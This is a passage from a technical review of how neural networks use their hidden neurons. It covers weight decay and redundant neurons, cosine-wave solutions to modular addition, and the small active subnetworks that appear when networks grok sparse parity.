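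Xu and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on alignment by training a 200-neuron ReLU network with one input on only four examples. The target function was the sum of two ReLU neurons, so 198 neurons were surplus. They chose large starting weights, which usually leave the neurons' directions almost unchanged during training. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the directions were still widely scattered. Weight decay then shrank the neurons until their sizes leveled off at around epoch 16,000. Their directions then drew together, and by epoch 80,000 they formed tight groups and the network's function was close to the target. The run also showed grokking.

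Weight decay causes this slow alignment by preventing the network from fitting its data exactly. A small error always remains, and its gradient keeps turning the neurons towards a few directions. Neurons that are inactive on every training example get no gradient from this error, so they keep their direction and shrink towards zero. The other neurons can all stay in use, but as copies of a few distinct ones. The theory covers only networks with one input and relies partly on assumptions drawn from the experiments. Weight decay doesn't always leave so many neurons in use. For example, a network trained on sparse parity ends up using only six to eight of its thousand neurons.

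### Groups of redundant neurons in image networks

Doimo and colleagues found redundancy in the wide last layers of image classifiers, where a whole group of different neurons carries the same information as another group. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen neurons were enough to keep a network's accuracy on its training images close to 100%.

| Task | Neurons in last hidden layer | Neurons that sufficed |
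|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even | 512 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 512 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 1,024 | 200 |

The CIFAR-10 layer could thus be divided at random into about five groups of neurons, each able to perform the task alone. To compare what the groups encoded, Doimo and colleagues tried to predict the activity of every neuron in the layer from a weighted sum of the activities in one group. The predictions were almost perfect, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons, as independent noise would be.

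The remaining neurons still helped on new images. Above the sizes in the table, the extra error compared with a large ensemble of networks was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so quadrupling the neurons halved it. This resembles the denoising solution in Goldt and colleagues' student networks. A network can therefore benefit from all 512 neurons even though almost any 100 of them would classify its training images correctly.

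This redundancy required weight decay and some training beyond the point where the full network stopped making errors on its training images. The CIFAR-10 network reached this point at about epoch 160, but random groups of 128 or 256 neurons needed up to 20 more epochs to stop making errors. Widening only the last layer didn't help if the rest of the network was too narrow to fit the training data.

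On ImageNet, even a last layer of 8,192 neurons showed no such redundancy. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and a random half of the layer couldn't reproduce the full layer's activity. So a layer with far more neurons than one task requires can still be too small for another.

The role of weight decay in duplication is not fully clear. The calculation for ReLU neurons shows that weight decay doesn't penalize duplicates, but this doesn't explain why they form. Goldt and colleagues' sigmoidal student networks developed duplicates without any weight decay, so it can't be necessary in every network.

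### One wide network or many narrow ones

If extra neurons only provided more copies or more chances of a lucky start, many narrow networks together might do as well as one wide network. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) tested this in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, using two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on a language task. They separately trained narrow versions of each network, some only a sixteenth as wide, and pooled the last-layer neurons from enough of them to match the wide network's total number of weights.

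Weighted sums of the activity of neurons pooled from the narrow networks couldn't fully reproduce the activity of the wide network's neurons, or vice versa, so each set had learned something the other lacked. But when Duzgun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each set, the wide network's neurons gave better accuracy. Adding the part of the wide network's activity that the pooled neurons couldn't reproduce made the pooled set more accurate, but adding the narrow networks' unique part to the wide network's set didn't improve accuracy. Networks half as wide as the original showed little of this difference.

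To show how the difference could arise, they built an artificial task. Each input contains five signals, s₁ to s₅, each equal to 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sign of

s₁ + s₂ + s₃·s₄·s₅

A first-layer neuron responds only if its weights strongly match a signal, which is rare at the start of training. Duzgun and colleagues compared one network that had 30,000 first-layer neurons with sets of narrower networks that had the same total number.

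| First-layer neurons in each network | Number of networks | Average accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 74.1% |
| 250 | 120 | 74.2% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 100% |
| 15,000 | 2 | 100% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 100% |

The narrow networks learned the first two signals, which are enough for 75% accuracy. These two agree half of the time, which determines the answer, and otherwise the network can only guess. The other three signals are useful only together, because knowing s₃ and s₄ doesn't help predict their product with s₅. Until a network can detect all three, the gradient does little to preserve the neurons that respond to them, and weight decay keeps shrinking those neurons' weights. A neuron that no longer responds to any input is unlikely to recover. A narrow network has so few neurons for each signal that it loses them all, while a wide one has enough for some to survive until all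 three signals become useful.

The 300 narrow networks had as many random starts between them as the widest network, so the number of starts can't explain its success. The right neurons had to be in the same network. In this task, a network needs surplus width to learn, even though a few well-trained neurons could detect the five signals afterwards. Duzgun and colleagues support this mechanism with experiments, not a proof, and the task doesn't explain why narrow image networks also learned features that the wide ones lacked.

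## Modular addition: a network that uses all 512 neurons

In the wide student networks of Goldt and colleagues, the surplus neurons became copies of a few useful ones. A network that learns modular addition can also use its surplus neurons, but almost no two of them are alike. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 17 + 9 is 3 modulo 23.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. It places the numbers around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit around the circle. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*,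 these transformers used between three and eight frequencies.

He and colleagues looked for the same solution in a two-layer network, where they could follow every weight. Addition modulo 23 has 23 × 23 = 529 possible input pairs. Each of the 512 hidden neurons has 23 incoming weights, one for each number. Given x and y, the neuron adds its weight for x to its weight for y and applies ReLU. It then multiplies the result by each of its 23 outgoing weights to give a score for each possible answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest total score across neurons. In the main runs, they trained the network on all 529 pairs without weight decay, which makes the finished solution easier to read.

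### A cosine in every neuron

After training, a plot of a neuron's incoming weights against the numbers 0 to 22 traces a cosine wave, and so does a plot of its outgoing weights:

θ[j] = α·cos(ωj + φ)

ξ[j] = β·cos(ωj + ψ)

Here θ[j] is the incoming weight for the number j, and ξ[j] is the outgoing weight for the answer j. The magnitudes α and β set the height of each wave, and the phases φ and ψ shift it sideways. The angle ω is k × 360°/23, where the frequency k is the number of complete waves that fit between 0 and 23. There are only 11 different frequencies, because at whole numbers a wave of any frequency from 12 to 22 passes through the same points as some wave of frequency 1 to 11.

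Each neuron's two waves have the same frequency, and the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one (ψ = 2φ). All 11 frequencies appear in the network, with roughly 47 neurons each. The phases of the neurons at each frequency are spaced almost evenly around the circle. All 512 neurons have similar magnitudes, so none is idle or dominant.

The solution hardly depends on ReLU. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square after training, without changing any weights, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used the plain sum or its cube instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. This is because the ReLU of a sum s equals s/2 + |s|/2. The s/2 terms cancel across neurons with evenly spaced phases. The |s|/2 term is the same for positive and negative sums, as the square is, so He and colleagues used the square in their theory to simplify the algebra.

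### One neuron's vote

With a squared activation, a neuron adds (θ[x] + θ[y])²·ξ[j] to the score of answer j. The sum of the two incoming cosines is

θ[x] + θ[y] = 2α·cos(ω(x − y)/2)·cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

and its square is

2α²·cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·[1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)]

The sum x + y has now appeared, but with a shift of 2φ. The outgoing wave, β·cos(ωj + 2φ), has the same shift. Multiplying the two gives three terms, and the shift drops out of the first:

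vote for j = α²β·cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·[cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the signal. It is largest when j is the right answer, whatever the neuron's phase. This requires ψ to equal 2φ, because any other outgoing phase would move the peak away from the right answer. The other two terms are noise, since they depend on the phase and can raise the scores of wrong answers.

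### How the phases cancel the noise

The noise disappears when the neurons at each frequency have equal magnitudes and their phases satisfy

Σ exp(2iφ) = 0 and Σ exp(4iφ) = 0

where the sums run over all neurons at that frequency. To picture this, draw each neuron as a point on a circle at twice its phase. The points must balance around the center, and they must balance again at four times the phase. (The paper's printed definition puts the sum inside a single exponential, which can never equal zero, but He and colleagues give the correct form in their online walkthrough.)

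Three neurons are enough for this. If their phases are 0, 60 and 120 degrees, doubling gives 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Doubling again gives 0, 240 and 480 degrees, the same three directions, since 480 degrees is the same angle as 120. Two neurons are not enough, because their doubled phases would have to be opposite, and doubling once more would make them coincide.

The table works this out for 3 + 7 at frequency 2. It gives the terms in the brackets for the right answer, 10.

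| Phase of neuron | Signal | First noise term | Second noise term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.37 | −0.07 | 2.30 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.58 | −0.83 | 0.75 |
| 120° | 1 | −1.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| All three | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The third neuron votes slightly against the right answer, yet the group needs it to cancel the noise from the other two.

For N neurons at one frequency, what remains is N·α²β·cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·cos(ω(x + y − j)). The factor containing x − y doesn't depend on the phase, so adding neurons can't cancel it. Expanding it splits the expression into three waves:

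N·α²β·[½cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2y − j))]

The last step is to sum over the 11 frequencies. For any whole number z, the 11 values of cos(ωz) add up to 11 if z is a multiple of 23 and to −½ otherwise. The sum therefore turns each wave into a single peak on a flat background. In units of N·α²β/2, every answer starts from a score of −1. The right answer gains 11.5, and the answers 2x and 2y (modulo 23) gain 5.75 each.

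When x and y differ, the right answer scores 10.5, the two false peaks score 4.75 and the other 20 answers score −1. For 3 + 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 14. When x and y are equal, all three peaks coincide and the right answer scores 22.

The false peaks come from squaring the sum of two waves, not from poor training. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) note in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that this squaring produces terms in x − y, 2x and 2y as well as in x + y. Even in the network with the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers, only two fifths of the variation in hidden activity depends on x + y alone.

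### How few neurons would be enough

With larger magnitudes, 33 neurons (three at each of 11 frequencies) would give exactly the same scores as 512 neurons with a squared activation and perfectly balanced phases.

Counting the independent patterns of activity across all 512 neurons also gives 33. At a given frequency, every neuron's squared sum is a mixture of three patterns: cos²(ω(x − y)/2), that factor times cos(ω(x + y)), and that factor times sin(ω(x + y)). Any three neurons whose doubled phases differ can therefore reproduce the activity of all the others at that frequency.

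A ReLU network needs a few more neurons because the half of ReLU that squaring leaves out adds noise terms that depend on φ and 3φ. Phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees do not cancel these terms, but five evenly spaced phases per frequency cancel every term up to 4φ and leave only small errors. This brings the total to 55 neurons.

Three neurons at a single frequency, with a squared activation, can answer every input correctly. The factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) is never zero modulo 23, so the right answer always has the highest score. McCracken and colleagues confirmed that networks can learn single-frequency solutions but found them rare, because their margins are poor. When x − y is 11 or 12, the factor at frequency 1 is about 0.005, so all the scores are nearly equal. With the same number of neurons and the same magnitudes, using all 11 frequencies instead of one makes the smallest gap between the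 right answer's score and the next highest about 1,500 times larger.

McCracken and colleagues compare using several frequencies to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders can identify it. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency gives high scores to a set of candidate answers, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. They estimate that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

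He et al. measured the benefit of variety by setting the weights of 128-neuron networks directly. They first limited the number of frequencies while letting the phases cover the whole circle, and then used all the frequencies but limited the range of phases.

| Frequencies | Loss | Range of phases | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0–72° | 4.82 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0–144° | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0–216° | 1.19 × 10⁻⁹ |
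| 8 | 2.99 × 10⁻⁸ | 0–288° | 3.54 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All 11 | 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0–360° | 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Phases crowded into a range of 72 degrees give a higher loss than the 3.14 a network would get by scoring all 23 answers equally. The loss rises again between ranges of 216 and 288 degrees. The noise terms depend on two and four times the phase, so they cancel when the phases evenly cover any multiple of 180 degrees, and 216 is closer to such a multiple than 288 is.

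All these networks had the same fixed weight magnitudes. In ordinary training the weights can grow, and a network with one frequency could reach a loss much lower than 1.64 by enlarging them. The ablation therefore measures how efficiently a network uses a given number of neurons of a given size. It doesn't show that the task requires all 11 frequencies.

### A race inside each neuron

Any list of 23 weights can be written as the sum of a constant and 11 cosine waves, one for each frequency. At the start of training, a neuron's weights mix all 11 frequencies, each with its own magnitudes and phases, so they look nothing like a single wave.

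He et al. worked out how this mixture changes under a squared activation when the starting weights are small. All the scores are then close to zero, so the network gives each answer a probability of about 1/23, regardless of what any one neuron contributes. One neuron's growth doesn't yet reduce the error that trains the others, so each develops as if it were alone. In Pinson's races, by contrast, fast neurons reduce the error before slow ones have grown.

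The frequencies within a neuron don't affect each other at this stage either, because products of waves with different frequencies add up to zero over the full table of sums. Each frequency follows three equations:

dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

dD/dt = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D

Here p is the modulus, 23, and D = 2φ − ψ is the misalignment, the angle between twice the incoming phase and the outgoing phase. The magnitudes grow while D is less than 90 degrees and shrink while it is greater. D moves towards zero from any starting value except 180 degrees, which explains why trained neurons have ψ = 2φ. Most of this change happens while the weights are still small. If D starts at 90 degrees and the two magnitudes start equal, β only about triples by the time D falls to 1 degree.

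Growth speeds up as the magnitudes increase, so a small lead widens. Suppose three frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes and with misalignments of 0, 60 and 90 degrees. According to the equations, when β for the first frequency has grown tenfold, β for the second has grown about fivefold and β for the third about threefold. When the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about ninefold and the third about fourfold.

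If all the frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. He et al. proved that this happens quickly and with high probability. With ordinary random weights, a larger starting magnitude also helps a frequency dominate.

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, but their ticket is a frequency within a neuron, while in Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis it is a subset of the network's weights. With 11 frequencies in each of 512 neurons, the network has 5,632 tickets. Each neuron has one winning frequency, and the others become negligible by comparison, but no neuron has to drop out for another to succeed.

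The random starts also spread the neurons over the frequencies without coordination. With 512 neurons, at least one will almost certainly learn each of the 11 frequencies. If each neuron in a 33-neuron network learned a frequency at random, at least one frequency would be missing about 40% of the time, and the phases would rarely balance. So although 33 neurons can represent the full solution, a much wider network is far more likely to reach it from random weights.

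### Why the neurons end up similar in size

Even when neurons grow independently, some may contribute little to the output. When He and colleagues trained networks with a squared activation, a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases often outgrew the rest and dominated the output. The accelerating growth that selects one frequency within a neuron also magnifies differences between neurons. He and colleagues note that normalized gradient descent, in which the length of each step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, can reduce this imbalance.

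Their ReLU networks didn't have this imbalance. In Kunin and colleagues' equations, a small ReLU neuron's percentage growth rate doesn't depend on its size, so starting out larger doesn't give a neuron a growing proportional lead over the others. But He and colleagues trained the main ReLU network with AdamW, a version of Adam, which also evens out step sizes, so the training method may explain part of the difference.

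The explanation is incomplete because He et al. proved the rule for the winning frequency with a squared activation, but observed neurons of nearly equal size with ReLU. For ReLU, they proved only that training largely preserves a single-frequency pattern once a neuron has one. Some weight leaks into multiples of the main frequency, but the gradient is only about a ninth as strong at three times that frequency and about a twenty-fifth as strong at five times.

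### Three stages of grokking

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained the network on a random 75% of the sums and added weight decay. The online walkthrough divides the run into three stages.

In the first stage, up to about step 2,200, the network memorizes its training sums. Accuracy on the held-out sums also reaches about 70%, but only because the network gives 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 the same answer. It gets a held-out sum right if the training data included the same two numbers in the opposite order, and wrong otherwise.

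The network learns mirrored training pairs first. Around step 1,000, it answers them correctly, but its accuracy on training sums without a mirror image has dropped to zero. It learns those sums later in the same stage. By then each neuron has a leading frequency but still contains the others, and the gaps in the table prevent the frequencies from developing independently.

The second stage lasts until about step 10,000. The gradient keeps increasing the leading frequencies while weight decay shrinks the weaker ones. As the neurons approach clean cosine waves, held-out accuracy rises to about 95%. In the third stage, the gradient has almost vanished, and weight decay slowly removes what is left of the other frequencies until accuracy approaches 100%.

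In this account, weight decay mainly prunes frequencies within neurons. He et al. show the weights of the first 20 neurons at several points in training, and each neuron ends up with a single frequency.

Such changes may barely show in the training loss. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 ReLU networks with 512 neurons on 80% of the sums modulo 31. Each number had separate weights for the first and second position, so the networks didn't automatically give a + b and b + a the same answer. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network kept perfect training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same steps, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

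The hidden neurons became useful before the network's own answers improved. At various points in training, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate set of outgoing weights to the training sums. With these weights, held-out accuracy reached 90% at step 6,500, over 3,000 steps before any of the networks reached 90% with its own outgoing weights. Over the same period of flat loss, the share of variation in hidden activity that depended only on the sum rose from about 2% to nearly 12%. Their training method takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving even when the loss is flat.

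### Modular-addition networks with dead neurons

Some networks trained on modular addition don't use all their neurons. McCracken and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on addition modulo 59, with widths from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. Before analyzing them, they deleted the neurons they considered dead, which were those whose summed input stayed below 0.01 on every addition problem.

These networks differed from He and colleagues' network in two ways that may matter. They were trained with a penalty on large weights, and they converted each number into a learned list of 128 values before passing it to the hidden neurons. In networks with one hidden layer, adding this conversion reduced the number of frequencies learned from all of them (about half the modulus) to typically between three and seven. McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

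The phases were also less regular than the theory assumes, with even spacing at a given frequency only about half of the time. In one network trained modulo 91, removing either of two groups of four neurons hardly affected accuracy. Each neuron in these groups combined several related frequencies, unlike the single-frequency neurons in the rest of the network.

The strongest evidence against networks using all their neurons comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113, with weight decay and random labels on 10% of the training sums. The weights of most neurons shrank steadily towards zero, while those of a few neurons grew. The growing weights were close to single-frequency waves, and nearly all of their growth came from the correctly labeled sums.

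Wang and colleagues explain this by adding weight decay to growth equations like those of He and colleagues. A frequency that starts small and badly aligned takes a long time to gain speed, and weight decay shrinks it while it does so. With decay of strength λ, a frequency gets only as far by time t as it would have got without decay by time

(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

apart from the shrinkage itself. This time never exceeds 1/λ, however long training lasts. If even the best frequency in a neuron needs longer than that to take off, the whole neuron fades. Weight decay thus turns a race within each neuron into a threshold that some neurons fail to reach.

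The strength of the decay also changed the outcome of training. Without decay, the network memorized every training sum, including those with wrong labels, and got none of the held-out sums right. With λ = 0.0001, it generalized but still memorized the wrong labels, and with λ = 0.0005, it generalized without memorizing them. With λ = 0.001, training failed to converge.

Even without wrong labels, some neurons may never develop a dominant frequency. Wang and colleagues trained a 50-neuron network on the complete table for addition modulo 7, with weak weight decay, and only about half of the neurons developed one. Their simplified equations predicted the correct frequency for 93% of those neurons.

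No experiment has isolated why these networks differ from the one He and colleagues trained. Wang and colleagues also used a different activation (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU), a larger modulus and separate weights for the two inputs. But weight decay has a clear role in the theory, and He and colleagues used none in the run where they found all 512 neurons at nearly equal size.

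## Sparse parity: a network that ends with six to eight neurons of a thousand

Networks trained on modular addition can end up using all their neurons or with many of them dead. On a task called sparse parity, almost all the neurons can stop contributing. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and found that six or eight of them were enough to produce all of its final answers.

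### The task

Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The answer is −1 if one or all three of them are −1, and 1 otherwise. The three positions are the same for every input, and the network has to learn them from examples.

Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help, as with the three-signal product in Duzgun and colleagues' task. There are 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40, and only the right choice gives a product that correlates with the answer. Gradient descent still does better than trying combinations at random. In a million training runs, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, saw none of the lucky early successes that random search would produce. They also proved for a simple case that the gradient is slightly larger on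 the relevant inputs from the start, so training can amplify these inputs long before accuracy improves.

Merrill and colleagues gave their network 1,000 training examples and used the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

where y is the right answer and f(x) is the network's output. The loss is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and from then on the example no longer corrects the weights. They trained with SGD, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. In the usual form of weight decay, these settings shrink every weight by a thousandth at each step.

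The network grokked, meaning its accuracy on new examples stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped to 100%. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the same long plateau for other parity tasks with hinge loss and weight decay.

### The active subnetwork

To count the neurons in use, Merrill and colleagues looked for what they call the active subnetwork.

1. Rank the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights.
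2. Remove neurons from the bottom of the ranking, leaving the weights of the others as they are.
3. Continue for as long as the remaining neurons give the same answer as the full network, 1 or −1, on every input in a chosen set.

The active subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude just as accuracy on new examples began to rise. In five runs, it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

This measure counts how many neurons are enough, not how many contribute. The ten identical neurons in the earlier example would count as six. The measure also ignores outgoing weights, so a neuron with large incoming weights and no effect on the output could count as active. A small active subnetwork therefore doesn't prove that the other 990 or so neurons are idle. Better evidence is that the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero.

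Merrill and colleagues also traced the neurons that were active at the end back through training. Until shortly before grokking, these neurons' weights were about as large on average as those of the other neurons, or of a random group of the same size. Then they grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights slowly decayed. The neurons that were largest when the network first fitted its training data grew a little more and then died out. Keeping only the largest neurons at that point would have kept the wrong ones, much as in Pinson's example of clusters that align at different speeds.

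At the grokking transition, the six or eight neurons that the network ended with began to reproduce the full network's answers on new examples, while the combined answers of all the other neurons matched those answers less and less. The same happened with a tenth of the weight decay, and with four relevant inputs instead of three.

### Three bits with eight, six or four neurons

Three numbers that can each be 1 or −1 have eight possible patterns, so one solution uses a neuron for each pattern. The neuron for (1, −1, 1) computes

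ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

and gives the other 37 inputs a weight of zero. When all three numbers match, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2. Each mismatch lowers it by 2, so the neuron outputs zero for every other pattern. Its outgoing weight is −0.5, because the product of 1, −1 and 1 is −1. Patterns with a product of 1 get an outgoing weight of 0.5. Exactly one neuron is active on any input, and the output is exactly the right answer. The same method needs 2ᵏ neurons for k bits. For two bits, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also arrives at four neurons as the smallest optimal network once the weights are normalized.

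Merrill and colleagues found a way to do it with six neurons. Four detect the four patterns whose product is 1. The other two each detect two of the patterns whose product is −1, although they also respond to one pattern whose product is 1. The table gives each neuron's formula and a check of the network on two inputs.

| Neuron | Outgoing weight | Output for (−1, −1, 1) | Output for (1, 1, −1) |
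|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9) | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's output | | 10 − 3 = 7 | −1 |

The first input has a product of 1. The first neuron wrongly pushes the output toward −1, but the second pushes it more strongly toward 1. The second input has a product of −1, and only the fourth neuron responds.

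Four neurons are enough if they use the sum of the three numbers, X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which determines the product. One neuron has no incoming weights and always outputs 1. The table shows what each neuron adds to the output.

| X | Constant | 2·ReLU(X − 1) | −ReLU(X + 1) | −ReLU(−X − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
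| 3 | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 1 |

A bias on the output could replace the constant neuron. That would leave three neurons, which matches Barak and colleagues' minimum of k neurons for k bits.

All five runs ended with six or eight neurons, and none with four. Based on these counts, Merrill and colleagues speculate that their networks learned variants of the six- and eight-neuron solutions.

The total weight penalty doesn't explain why training stops at six or eight. Suppose the output must reach at least 1 in the right direction, so that the hinge loss is zero. In the eight-neuron solution, each neuron has incoming weights of length 2, counting the bias, and an outgoing weight of size 0.5. The smallest sum of squares for a ReLU neuron is twice the product of these two numbers, which gives 2 for each neuron and 16 in total. The four-neuron solution comes to 18, but a version without the constant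 neuron comes to 16:

f = 1.5·ReLU(X − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(X + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(1 − X) − 1.5·ReLU(−X − 1)

The first two terms give the right answer when X is 1 or 3 and add nothing otherwise. Adding four neurons, one for each remaining pattern, gives a six-neuron solution whose total is also 16. (The six neurons in the table total about 266, so a trained network is unlikely to have those exact weights.) Weight decay therefore penalizes the four-, six- and eight-neuron solutions equally, and splitting any of their neurons into copies wouldn't raise the total. The small number of neurons that remain must result from how neurons grow and shrink during training.

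### Competition between a dense and a sparse subnetwork

Merrill and colleagues interpret grokking as a competition. A dense subnetwork fits the training examples first, and a sparse one that has learned the rule later takes over. The two affect each other through their shared loss. Once the sparse neurons push the network's output for an example past 1, that example no longer changes the dense neurons' weights, and weight decay shrinks them unopposed. Shrinking by a thousandth per step, the dense neurons would lose nearly two thirds of their size in about 32 passes through the training data.

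*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion by Kaarel and Dmitry on the forum LessWrong, considers why the general solution should win over memorization. The general solution uses the same weights for every example, while memorizing takes some extra weight for each one, so the general solution can reach the same outputs with less total weight. Memorizing comes first because each example needs only a small adjustment, which gradient descent finds quickly.

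The early network may do more than memorize. Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and division. Before grokking, the division network got almost no new examples right, but the addition network did better than chance. Its accuracy matched the share of new sums that appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped. It had already learned that order doesn't matter in addition, as He and colleagues' network did in its first stage.

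However, this evidence comes from addition, and parity has no such halfway rule for a network to learn. Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found in *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* that a parity network relies on spurious features while it overfits, and that its features line up with the relevant inputs only later. So early in training, a parity network may be closer to pure memorization than an addition network is.

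The network's weights can still be moving towards the rule during the plateau. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different points of the plateau, on Merrill and colleagues' parity task and two others. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to when the network later generalized. Late in the plateau, while accuracy on new examples was still at chance, larger increases made the network generalize earlier and larger decreases made it generalize later. These late changes hardly affected which solution the network reached, since error stayed low along the straight line between its final weights and those of the undisturbed run. The network seems to be committed to a solution well before its accuracy on new examples improves, and weight decay then affects how quickly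 it gets there.

The link between grokking and sparsity is weaker than the competition account suggests. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how evenly a layer's n neurons share the work:

participation = (Σa)² / (n·Σa²)

where a is the length of a neuron's outgoing weights. The result is 1 if all neurons are equal. If eight neurons out of 1,000 are equal and the rest are zero, it is 0.008. On a parity task with 20 inputs, participation was only 0.15 although the networks generalized without any delay, so a network can become sparse without grokking. The reverse also happened. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron's gradient the same length before passing it to the optimizer, networks trained on addition modulo 31 still grokked, with a participation of 0.99. A sparse subnetwork is therefore not necessary for grokking.

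### Why start with a thousand neurons

Eight neurons can hold the solution, but wider networks learned it more reliably. Barak and colleagues trained networks with only as many neurons as relevant inputs, and these succeeded only with larger batches of examples. Beyond a certain width, adding neurons didn't speed up learning. This is further evidence that training isn't a random search, which would get faster with every added neuron.

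Those experiments used new examples at every step. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied training with a limited number of examples and found that wider networks need fewer of them. The paper describes width as a parallel search for "lottery ticket" neurons, whose starting weights let them learn the relevant inputs from less data. This is close to Frankle and Carbin's conjecture, but for single neurons. It doesn't establish whether the final neurons could have learned the task alone. Testing that requires retraining them.

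Kaarel asks when a good circuit first appears. It might be present in the starting weights and grow exponentially from the first step, becoming visible only near the end. Or the weights might wander until they happen on a small version of the circuit, which then grows. The average sizes that Merrill and colleagues plotted are consistent with both possibilities, because a neuron can turn towards the relevant inputs without getting larger.

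### Beyond small tasks

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) tested the competition account in BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT soon did well on ordinary sentence pairs, but it did well only much later on pairs designed to mislead it, such as two sentences with the same words in a different order. If a sparse subnetwork had replaced a dense one, the two should have overlapped little, and the model should have needed fewer parts.

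Neither happened in BERT. Bhaskar and colleagues removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork they found, including those that failed on the misleading pairs. Several of these heads simply detected repeated words. As the model learned to handle the misleading pairs, it took a larger subnetwork to match its performance on them. Training seems to have added to BERT's early shortcuts instead of replacing them. The experiment did not test single neurons, though, because the pruning method could remove only heads and whole layers of neurons, and it never removed any of the layers.

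Dmitry calls the sparsity explanation useful but suspects it misses many interesting cases. In Dmitry's experiments with Nina Rimsky, networks often learned modular addition without weight decay, and most of the designs they tried began to generalize before training accuracy passed 50%. The choice of optimizer and a high learning rate mattered a lot. Dmitry still thinks competition between circuits largely explains modular addition.

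### Differences from modular addition

He and colleagues' addition network and the parity network differ in several ways that could explain their opposite outcomes.

| | Addition network | Parity network |
|---|---|---|
| Useful patterns | 11 frequencies, each at many phases | 8 patterns of three inputs |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Hinge |
| Weight decay | None in the main run | 0.01 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | SGD |
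| Hidden neurons | 512 | 1,000 |
| How researchers judged use | Size and pattern of each neuron's weights | Pruning until an answer changes |

Participation depends on the task. With the same standard training method, Sager and colleagues measured a participation of about 0.60 on addition modulo 31. On parity it was 0.15 with about 2,000 training examples and 0.08 with about 300. The tasks also differ in their numbers of inputs and outputs, so the comparison isn't a clean test of how many useful patterns each one has.

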